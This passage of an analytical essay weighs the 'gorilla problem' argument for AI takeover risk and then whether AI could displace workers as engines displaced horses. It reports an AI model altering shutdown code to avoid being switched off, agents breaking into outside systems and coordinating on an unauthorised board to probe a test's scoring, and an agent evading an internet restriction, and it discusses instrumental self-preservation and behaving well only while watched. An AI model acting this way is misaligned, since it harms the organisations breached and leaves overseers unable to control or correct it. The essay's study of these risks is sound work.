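2. Humans have this power because of their intelligence.
3. AI may come to surpass humans in the same abilities.
4. Nothing guarantees that the aims of such AI would include human interests.

The conclusion is that humanity's fate would depend on AI, as the gorillas' fate depends on humans, and that it could go badly.

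The first three premises, if strong enough, would be sufficient to show that people would depend on the AI. Even a benevolent AI would control people's fate if it surpassed them in everything that gives them power. The premise about aims is needed to show that people might come to harm. Pettit would object without that premise, since he objects even to a kind master. Many people would happily depend on something that was certain to look after them, and for them the argument depends on the lack of any guarantee that the AI would do so.

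There is also a gap between the second and third premises. Intelligence may explain why humans rule over gorillas, but it may not be enough on its own to give power to anything that has it. Most of the serious objections concern this gap. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to fellow researchers, passes over it quickly. In his reconstruction of Turing's thinking, human power comes from intelligence, so more intelligent systems would be more powerful, and people "obviously" could not keep power over them forever.

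### Do other species depend on people?

Humans have much less control over some animals than over gorillas. Cities have tried for centuries to get rid of rats and have failed. In 1932 the Australian government sent soldiers with machine guns against about 20,000 emus that were eating farmers' wheat in Western Australia. By the commanding officer's count, they killed fewer than a thousand. Health workers have wiped out only two infectious diseases, smallpox in people and rinderpest in cattle. The species that depend most on human decisions tend to be large, breed slowly, and need particular places to live.

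People are large and breed slowly, but they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, so they might resemble rats more than gorillas if an AI system tried to eliminate them. This is a fair point about extinction but a weaker one about domination, since rats survive without influencing what people do next. The emus also won only temporarily. Two years later the authorities paid a bounty for dead emus, and hunters claimed it for more than 50,000 birds in six months. When people fail to control an animal, they have often not tried for long or not cared enough to pay for it.

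### Intelligence or culture?

Intelligence alone may not explain why humans dominate other animals. A lone human without tools poses little threat to a gorilla. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success to culture, meaning knowledge that groups accumulate and individuals copy, often without understanding why it works. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The diet of the local Aboriginal people included nardoo, a fern that is poisonous without careful preparation. The explorers ate it without following the whole procedure and starved even though their stomachs were full. They were no less intelligent than the local people, but they lacked knowledge built up over several thousand years.

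Experiments also suggest that any decisive advantage a young child has over an ape is mainly in learning from other people. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else use it.

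Bostrom can accept most of this objection, since he already includes language, social organisation and the slow build-up of knowledge in his preface. He treats a modest difference in brains as the start of the process, and Henrich could agree that only an unusual kind of animal could have started it. The objection is stronger against short versions of the argument, including the Oxford Martin School's summary, in which cleverer brains lead directly to dominance.

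Culture may also be easier for machines to acquire than for explorers. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written. Russell told CNN that the training text runs to 20 or 30 trillion words, so a model starts with more of the accumulated instructions than any person could read. Programs can also share what they have found without the years it takes to teach a child. But training on text does not give AI systems the other things that make human groups powerful, such as factories, property, armies and legal authority. They still need people to build the chips and keep the power stations running.

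If power comes from cooperation, though, the right comparison is between AI and humanity as a whole. A system could outperform every individual scientist and still be like Burke and Wills, who were clever but alone among people who knew how to live in the Australian interior. Test scores would then be a poor guide to the danger. It would matter more whether AI systems could coordinate with each other over long periods and keep themselves supplied without human help.

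### From capability to power

Some critics deny that a machine could surpass human intelligence overall. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell responds in *Human Compatible* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody can call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees". To gain power, a machine would have to surpass people on the dimensions that matter for gaining it, but not on every dimension. Russell makes this point when he dismisses the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, replying that arithmetic does not equip anything to do so.

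Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more useful objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Human biology has hardly changed in thousands of years, but better knowledge and tools have given people enough power to alter the climate. People can use AI to increase their own power in the same way. On this view, a more capable system becomes more powerful only as people connect it to things and give it permission to act, and they can decide how much of each to allow even if they cannot stop capabilities from improving.

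Their proposals for keeping that decision in human hands are deliberately ordinary. Engineers already give programs only the access a task requires, monitor them, and build in fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor also think an organisation is unlikely to give a system a consequential role before the system has proved reliable in smaller ones. Gorillas had no such controls over humans, because humans did not need their permission for anything.

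But organisations have reasons to give permission freely. The wholesale company in the earlier example let its agents pay suppliers because having a person approve every payment would have cost money, and its competitors were presumably doing the same. Each grant of access can be sensible, yet together they can leave a company unable to pay its staff with the agents switched off. A good record in small matters also does not show how a system would behave with more at stake, just as honesty in a junior clerk does not yet make the clerk a safe choice for treasurer. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that firms have always had to decide whom to trust with the accounts, and have developed audits and insurance to help.

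Most people see switching the system off as the last resort. Russell has complained that people who suggest it talk "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". Hinton told RNZ that a superintelligent AI might manipulate people into keeping it running. Both men assume a system far more capable than any that exists, so they do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will get so far ahead of people who also have AI. The two sides disagree partly about how large the difference in ability will become, and partly about how people behave when caution is expensive.

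### Gorillas did not design humans

People might also be able to design AI to care about them, a chance the gorillas never had with early humans. Campanella (2024) writes that the gorillas' ancestors produced the human line "by pure chance", whereas engineers make AI by design. Russell notes that AI, unlike an alien invasion, "is something over which we have some say", and the Oxford Martin School's summary likewise states that humans "get to make the first move".

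This is probably the largest difference between the two cases, but "design" overstates what developers do when they make a language model. Russell asked CNN's readers to picture a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion adjustable links. Developers tune the links until the system is good at predicting the next word in human text, then train it further by rewarding some answers and penalising others, which Russell compares to saying "good dog" and "bad dog". Nobody specifies what the finished system wants, or whether it wants anything. Russell answered "To a first approximation? No" when CNN asked whether people know how such systems work.

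In his 2024 talk Russell described the problem by imagining an aviation industry that had given up on aeroplanes and instead bred larger and larger birds, until some had wingspans of 200 feet and could carry passengers. Regulators refused to certify them because in tests the birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. Most current AI developers are in the position of these breeders, who have far more influence over their birds than gorillas had over early humans, but much less than an engineer has over a wing. Russell wants developers to switch to systems whose parts they understand, which would make the comparison with gorillas much weaker than it is now.

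### Would a clever machine want control?

The most famous objection is to the premise that nothing guarantees friendly aims. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, which does not involve wanting anything in particular. In his view, people associate intelligence with ambition because the intelligence they know best evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, and engineers do not need to reproduce that ambition.

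Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads some animals to dominate others. LeCun has since pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another. He thinks that the desire to dominate belongs to social species and that someone would have to build it into a machine on purpose.

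Russell's reply grants that machines have no such instinct. He writes that a machine with the objective of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch if it is intelligent enough to understand that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Survival is useful for fetching coffee, as it would be for curing cancer or calculating digits of pi, even though the machine places no value on its own existence and nobody has programmed it to survive. Money, information and influence over people are useful for many goals too. Fortune reports that Hinton expects intelligent systems to quickly develop two such subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.

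This answers Pinker and LeCun on instinct, but it does not show that every system with a goal would seek control, because resisting people can also put the goal at risk. Suppose the coffee machine scores a delivered cup at 100 points and estimates a 1 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch would gain it at most one point on average. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone will notice the tampering and cancel the errand, disabling the switch would also lose it about five points on average, so the machine would do better to leave the switch alone.

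The calculation changes if the task takes years, if people are likely to object to how the machine does it, or if the machine predicts with high confidence that nobody would notice. Russell's argument therefore applies much better to a powerful system with a long project than to the machines people have used so far. This makes the argument hard to test, because a system that follows the calculation would behave well while it was weak and closely watched, and its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do later.

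LeCun also argued, in a public exchange with Russell in 2019, that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Russell's reply is the King Midas problem. A person who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible will soon add a speed limit, then a rule against swerving, then one against pushing other cars aside. Engineers can find a car's missing rules in simulators and test drives, but they might not be able to correct a mistake in a system that affects the whole world at once.

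Russell has a second reply, based on language models, which does not depend on anyone choosing a bad objective. Developers train these models to imitate the writing of people, who have goals. Russell argued in his 2024 talk that a system trained this way is likely to acquire similar goals and then pursue them on its own behalf. His example was the chatbots that have tried to persuade users to marry them, which he called a normal goal for a human but a deviant one for a machine. If he is right, LeCun's point about evolution is weaker, because an AI that never had to compete for mates or territory could still acquire goals from the writing of humans, who did.

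Russell accepts that a guarantee might be possible. He has spent years studying what he calls assistance games, mathematical problems in which a machine must act in people's interests but is uncertain what those interests are. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine can infer that it was probably about to do something unwanted, so it has a reason to let the person switch it off. Russell says researchers can prove, under certain assumptions, that people would be happy with the result. But he told his audience that no such machine was available yet to replace ChatGPT, and that the problem is much harder with real people because they are inconsistent and there are many of them.

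### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, nearly all the evidence about what such systems would do came from thought experiments and laboratory tests. RNZ cites one test in which Palisade Research reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model had altered shutdown code to avoid being switched off, despite clear instructions. In 2026, however, AI agents reached computer systems outside their developers' laboratories without permission.

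The most serious case began in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

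At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, going back to April, in which three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training of its most capable models.

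These cases support Russell's reply to Pinker and LeCun. The Hugging Face agents used other people's computers to pursue a goal related to a test. Nobody had given them an instinct for conquest, and on METR's account they were not trying to rule anyone. The messages also matter because, if human power rests on cooperation, hundreds of agents organising against their developer's intentions are more relevant to the species comparison than one agent that does very well in an exam.

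They are still a long way from the gorilla problem. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so breaking into systems was close to what it had asked for, but they broke into the wrong ones. Results from misconfigured evaluations likewise reflect the people who set them up as much as the models. METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they did and wrote, which is better evidence than investigators have about gorillas but may not capture the real causes of the agents' behaviour. People also found the agents, contained them and stopped further training without having to negotiate with them.

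The containment was slower than it might have been. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's case, which relies on developers to limit what agents can reach and to notice when the limits fail. Two of the best-funded AI companies failed at this in the same year, with agents whose apparent aims were quite modest, though the incidents do not show that it is impossible.

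### Protected species and useful ants

Even if people did come to depend on AI, it would not necessarily destroy them, just as humans do not destroy every species they could. Mountain gorillas numbered only a few hundred in the 1980s. Armed rangers, vets and tourists' money helped them recover to more than a thousand by 2018, when the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved them from critically endangered to endangered. Accounts that use gorillas as a warning should also mention these efforts to protect them.

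Gorillas protected by guards still depend on people. They recovered because enough people liked them, after other people had taken most of their land. Governments could withdraw the protection, and gorillas would have no say. Many species that people find less appealing have had no guards at all. The example is reassuring only if AI would come to value people as some people value gorillas, and it cannot show that AI would.

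The AI researcher Katja Grace has a different reason for hope. In a post about the saying "we don't trade with ants", Grace (2023) disputes its assumption that a much more powerful creature has no reason to bargain with a weaker one. She points out that ants could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops, or leaving the house when asked.

Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. An ant eats about two milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if the ants accept sugar. She allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip an animal's carcass in a few weeks, a rate she estimates at about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour, so at those prices a cafeteria owner ought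 to hire the ants.

Grace concludes that people do not trade with ants because the two cannot communicate. Ants cannot learn what people want or that they would get something in return, and they may be unable to keep a promise for five minutes. People and AI systems can already communicate, so the main obstacle to trade would be absent. She adds that an AI system need not share all its concepts with people to make a deal, just as telling ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would improve relations with them.

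That example is a threat, which shows a weakness in the argument. On Pettit's definition, a credible threat is a form of interference, and an ant that moved because of one would be obeying. Communication makes trade possible, but it also makes coercion easier. People cannot force ants to clean a floor because ants do not understand orders, whereas slaves did, and their owners had little need to offer them a fair price. To trade with AI, people would need something to sell and some assurance that the AI would not just take it.

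On the first condition, Grace expects that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, and that people will then be less useful to AI than talking ants could be to people. But she sees no reason why this must happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. A million ants will work all day for $5 of sugar, but people could live on niche work only while competition from machines left their wages high enough to pay rent.

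## Could AI do to workers what engines did to horses?

Horses were more like paid workers than ants are. People fed and stabled them in return for labour until engines could do the work for less. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their role as the most important factor in production, just as horses had lost theirs in farming when tractors replaced them.

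Leontief (1979) had already used horses to criticise the usual measure of productivity, output per worker. If tractors gradually replace a farm's horses while the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse rises, so by this measure the horses are most productive just before the last one is replaced. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that employers need their workers.

According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. Growing cities needed horses to pull carriages and omnibuses. Then engines became small enough for cars and tractors, and by 1960 only three million horses were left, a fall of about 86 percent.

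Economists often accuse people who fear automation of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee joke that someone in the early 1900s could have made the same accusation against people who expected engines to replace horses, citing decades of growth as evidence, and would have been wrong within a generation.

Like Wiener, Leontief thought computers would be the turning point for people because they replaced thought as well as muscle. In a 1982 passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2016), he wrote that this was happening in services as well as in factories. In another passage, reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions.

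His forecast seemed well timed, because American unemployment had risen from one business cycle to the next and passed 10 percent in 1982. But as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out, unemployment has generally stayed far below that level since, and median real wages have not fallen as he feared. Four decades of computer use are evidence against his forecast, but weaker evidence against the comparison with horses, whose numbers also grew for a long time before they collapsed.

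### What people have that horses lacked

The fall in horse numbers is a misleading guide to what might happen to people, because owners had no reason to breed horses they could not use, whereas people do not have children to supply employers. The equivalent for people would be a fall in the demand for labour, which would reduce wages or the number of jobs while as many people as before had to live on the earnings.

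Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that this could happen, but point out that people, unlike horses, can own capital. People own all the shares in companies, directly or through pension funds, so they could distribute the income from machines to replace lost wages. Alaska already does something similar with oil, paying part of the state's revenue from it into a fund that sends every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. People can also vote, as Alaskans did when they approved the fund by two to one, and as a last resort they can revolt.

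This reply suggests how people might avoid poverty if they lost their work, but not how they would keep it. Shareholders would also benefit more than others. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of any society has generally owned little more than 5 percent of its wealth. Someone who earns $40,000 a year would need about twenty-one Alaskan dividends to replace her wages. If she owned no shares, she would depend on other people's willingness to share theirs, or on her vote. The reply assumes that her vote would still count for as much after employers had stopped needing her.

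### How automation can add jobs

So far people have mostly kept their work because machines have taken over tasks more often than whole jobs. Suppose translators at an agency spend ten hours on each document, and software takes over nine of those hours. The translators spend the remaining hour checking the result, so the same staff can handle ten times as many documents. If the agency lowers its price and gets ten times as many orders, nobody loses a job. If it gets only five times as many, it needs half as many hours of work as before. Automation can raise or lower employment in a trade, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

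If the software takes over the tenth hour as well, translators will not be rehired, however many orders come in. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that demand for transport has grown enormously over the past century, but this did not keep horses in work once engines could do the whole job. People's wants may be unlimited, but that guarantees employment only while satisfying them takes some human labour.

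Economists David Autor and Neil Thompson have argued that wages depend on which tasks technology removes from an occupation. If it removes the tasks that need little expertise, the occupation may employ fewer people at higher wages, but if it removes the expert tasks, wages may fall. A translator who used to write translations and now only corrects the punctuation in a machine's has probably lost the expert tasks, so her pay may fall.

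Workers who lose their jobs in one trade can also find work in another. Customers who pay less for translation have more to spend elsewhere, and technology creates new tasks, such as programming computers. Economists regard these new tasks as the most powerful way technology helps workers, provided people do them better or more cheaply than machines.

AI could break this pattern only if it learned new tasks about as quickly as they appeared and did them for less than a person's wage. When machines took over physical work, people moved into work that relied on their minds, but horses had no other skill to offer. AI that matched people at most intellectual work would compete with them for the new jobs as well as the old ones. Even imperfect AI could compete, because employers buy the cheapest option that meets the quality they want.

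People could also suffer if new work came late. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation. It separates employment at existing American firms from employment at later entrants across 84 industries between 1978 and 1998. Groups of new firms kept about 80 percent of the jobs they started with. An early survey of existing employers could therefore miss many of the jobs a technology would eventually create. This is a reason not to treat the first losses as the final result, but a fifty-year-old clerk who loses a job may not be able to wait for new firms to form.

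### Comparative advantage at ten cents an hour

Some economists argue that people would still have work even if AI became better at everything, because of comparative advantage. The idea, which goes back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century, is that two parties can both gain from trade if each does the work for which it gives up the least other work, even when one is better at all of it.

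Suppose that in an hour an AI unit can write 100 reports or carry out 20 repairs, while a person can write one report or carry out one repair. The AI is much faster at both, but it could write five reports in the time it takes to do one repair, while the person could write only one. If the person does one repair instead of writing one report, the AI can do one repair fewer and write five more reports. Together they then complete the same number of repairs and four more reports. Both gain if the AI gives the person between one and five reports for each repair.

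The argument is sound, but it does not show how much money the person's work will be worth. Suppose anyone can hire an AI unit for $2 an hour. At 20 repairs an hour, each repair costs 10 cents, so no customer will pay a person more than that. The person does one repair an hour and therefore earns at most 10 cents an hour. Writing reports would bring in only 2 cents an hour, so the person still gains from doing repairs and trading, but can't live on the income.

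The price of an AI hour sets the limit on the person's wage:

| Price of an AI hour | Cost of an AI report | Cost of an AI repair | Most a person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $3 | $15 | $15 |
| $40 | 40 cents | $2 | $2 |
| $2 | 2 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |

Horses had a comparative advantage in something too. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) notes that they are still strong, fast and capable, but after their numbers peaked, an extra horse was no longer worth its feed and care. A minimum wage would not solve this problem for people. If a person's work were worth only 10 cents an hour and the law forbade employers to pay so little, they would use AI instead, and the person would be unemployed rather than badly paid.

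The dollar figures don't show that workers can now buy more reports. At these prices, an hour of repairs buys five reports, while a person working without AI could write only one in that time. Anyone who wanted only reports and repairs would be better off. But people also need food and housing, which both require land, and cheaper reports give landlords no reason to lower rents. Whether workers end up poor depends largely on how much AI also lowers the price of such necessities.

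Wages could hold up for longer if computing power stayed scarce. If companies could not build data centres fast enough to meet demand, they would charge what an hour of AI time was worth in its most valuable use, however little it cost to run. If that price were $300 an hour, few customers would use AI for a repair that a person would do for less than $15. Comparative advantage would then support a tolerable wage. But the high price would also give companies, including some of the world's richest, a strong reason to build more data centres, and the wage would fall as they eased the shortage.

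Workers are better protected when customers want a person to do the work, because no AI can supply that at any price. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this preference the biggest barrier to a fully automated economy. Their examples include plays, sport, bars where the regulars come for the hospitality, and teachers and therapists who form bonds with the people they help. If a customer wants a human repairer for the conversation, the 10-cent limit no longer applies.

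It is less clear how many people could earn a living this way. Displaced workers would compete with each other for these jobs, and their customers would need an income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubt that demand would necessarily be high enough in the long run. People still pay to ride and race horses, and prefer them to engines for this, but they keep far fewer than 21 million.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

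Brynjolfsson has since looked for early signs of displacement in records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up. They then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

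The researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment across these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations now had about 89 and the others about 110. The first number is 19 percent lower than the second, which is the source of the widely repeated 19 percent figure. It measures how far employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen behind that of their peers, not how many have lost their jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

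Employers opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others, and base pay hardly differed. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask its Claude models to complete a task for them, which replaces work, or to help them with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where a larger share of requests were to complete tasks, but showed no similar pattern where a larger share were for help.

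Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than what people learn on the job. That would explain why a firm might keep its senior accountant and stop recruiting juniors, though the firm would eventually run short of senior accountants.

The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, who may have had other troubles, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the shortfall in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, halved from about 18 to 9 percentage points. AI may therefore explain less of the gap than it seems to, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, if AI harms graduates because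 it can do what they learned at university.

The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points there, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with about 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration. So something has happened to young office workers, but the 19 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole American economy.

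Government records that match employees to employers offer better coverage. Tucker (2026) used them in *You're (not) Hired* to study workers aged 22 to 24. In the 20 percent of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. This supports the direction of the ADP result. But Tucker also found that hiring dropped immediately, which is surprisingly fast for a technology that most firms had not yet adopted.

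### Was it remote work?

The main rival explanation is that remote work made employers less willing to hire juniors. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer people who already know the job. The two explanations are hard to separate because AI and remote work affect much the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank high on exposure to both, while electricians and janitors rank low.

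Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, a large difference in exposure to either (two standard deviations) was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

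They also found that firms and regions that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. They had no comparable measure of which employers had adopted AI. The management scholar Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that the study's measures of remote work were very indirect and its measures of AI use even weaker. But he did not argue that AI was to blame. Employers had told him that AI was mainly an excuse for layoffs and hiring freezes they wanted anyway.

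Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by looking at jobs that are hard to do from home. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are highly exposed to AI but mostly work on site. Among jobs like these, young workers still fared worse where exposure was higher. When the researchers adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the shortfall in the most exposed group fell only from about 18 to 15 points. They also repeated the rival analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. They think the results differ mostly because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs, largely from LinkedIn.

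The timing supports remote work as an explanation for the start of the decline. The Harvard economist David Deming notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post on his newsletter Forked Lightning, that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The timing of the later decline supports this explanation less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had lost their relative gains from the pandemic and were roughly back to where they had been in 2018 and 2019. They then kept falling behind for more than three years.

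Deming suggests that the two causes may be connected, because remote work forced firms to break junior jobs into separate written tasks, which were then easy to automate. If he is right, remote work may have started the decline and AI may have continued it, and a statistical comparison will not clearly establish which mattered more. The cause matters because managers can learn to train beginners remotely or bring them back to the office, but neither would help much if the beginners' tasks no longer needed a person.

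### The graduates of 2026

If AI were rapidly closing off entry-level work, the summer of 2026 should have been a bad time to graduate. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate. The paper covers people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer students. Because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, the paper compares summer 2026 with earlier summers. The group's average summer unemployment rate had ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 percent since 2022, according to TechRadar.

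Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. They then added graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

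These survey results are more compatible with the payroll results than they seem. The survey counts a graduate who hoped to be a market analyst but took a job in a shop as employed, but she is missing from the payroll of the firm that would once have hired her. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the ADP data fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss elsewhere. The survey also includes few people of any one age in any one occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect, though it is much better evidence against a sudden collapse.

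Unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.7 percent in June 2026, against 4.1 percent for all workers, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported by KERA News (2026). But Employ America points out that graduates' position had been getting worse for years before ChatGPT. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. A weak job market for beginners in general would explain both trends better than AI does.

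### How many firms use AI?

AI probably did not start the fall in junior hiring, because few employers were using it at the time. In the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, only 3.7 percent reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America. Junior hiring had already been falling for more than a year. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* notes that the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so later figures may not be comparable.

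So few firms were using AI by late 2023 that it is unlikely to have affected jobs across the economy. The adoption figure is only a rough guide, though, because the survey counts firms, and a bank with 50,000 employees uses more AI than a barber. Employees also use chatbots that their employers do not report, and surveys of workers have found that close to half use AI. Employers might also stop recruiting because they expect to need fewer people soon, so hiring could fall before adoption rose. This might explain some of the immediate drop Tucker found, but it seems unlikely that many firms reached this conclusion within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

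### Forecasts of job loss

None of these studies found the kind of job loss described in the best-known forecasts. According to Raderman's *AI isn't really stealing jobs yet* (2025), the most extreme estimates had American unemployment rising to 20 percent, while more modest ones, which he found more realistic, had AI displacing millions of workers over a decade.

If unemployment reached 20 percent, roughly 27 million more Americans would be out of work than at the June 2026 rate, and the labour market would be the worst since the 1930s. If AI displaced a few million workers over ten years, it would be painful for those people but hard to see in the national figures, because American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million workers in an ordinary month. The evidence to mid-2026 fits the modest forecasts but does not rule out the extreme one, which is about AI systems more capable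 than those most firms had been using.

Some predictions can already be checked. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Their results do not support that worry. They also report that Sam Altman had expected more displacement by now than has occurred. The latest date in Dario Amodei's forecast for entry-level office work is still several years away. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought it unlikely that machines would replace human labour within a decade, and they were right, though they declined to predict much beyond that.

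The long record of failed alarms is a good reason to doubt the next one, but horses also had a long record of staying in work before engines replaced them. Better evidence of a coming collapse would be falling employment among experienced workers as well as beginners, falling wages in exposed jobs, and people leaving those jobs without finding others at similar pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw neither of the first two in the payroll data to June 2026. They also warn that their measures capture AI's use in existing tasks and largely miss any new kinds of work it creates.

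Raderman is more immediately concerned that the United States could not cope well with even a moderate shock. The average state pays unemployment benefits too slowly to meet federal standards, and 16 percent of payments in 2024 contained errors. Federal funding for running the system has shrunk by about a third since the early 2000s. The country could fix these problems without first settling whether AI or remote work kept graduates from getting their first jobs.

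## Can losing work lead to losing power?

Governments have reasons to support unemployed workers. Those workers can vote, other workers pay the taxes that fund their benefits, and police officers with unemployed relatives might hesitate to break up a protest. Some researchers argue that advanced AI would weaken all of these reasons if it took over enough work. People could then lose power over their governments even if no AI revolted.

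Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in most detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A government that wants taxes and soldiers has to keep its citizens reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whatever it thinks of them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

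In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the narrower argument that states and companies care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power. If AI brought in the money instead, states and companies would lose their incentive to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

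The AI systems in both accounts may do exactly what their operators ask. The argument therefore differs from the fear of a sudden takeover by more capable systems, and making AI more obedient would not solve the problem it describes.

### From the payroll to the state

The first step is that employers have several reasons to automate. A competitor that kept its clerks would have had to charge more than the wholesale company in the earlier example. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employers of people must also obey rules on minimum wages, safety and social security that do not apply to software. And once young people expect AI to take over a task, fewer of them will learn it, which gives employers another reason to automate. The argument assumes that most human work would end up earning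 little, though whether wages would collapse is a separate dispute.

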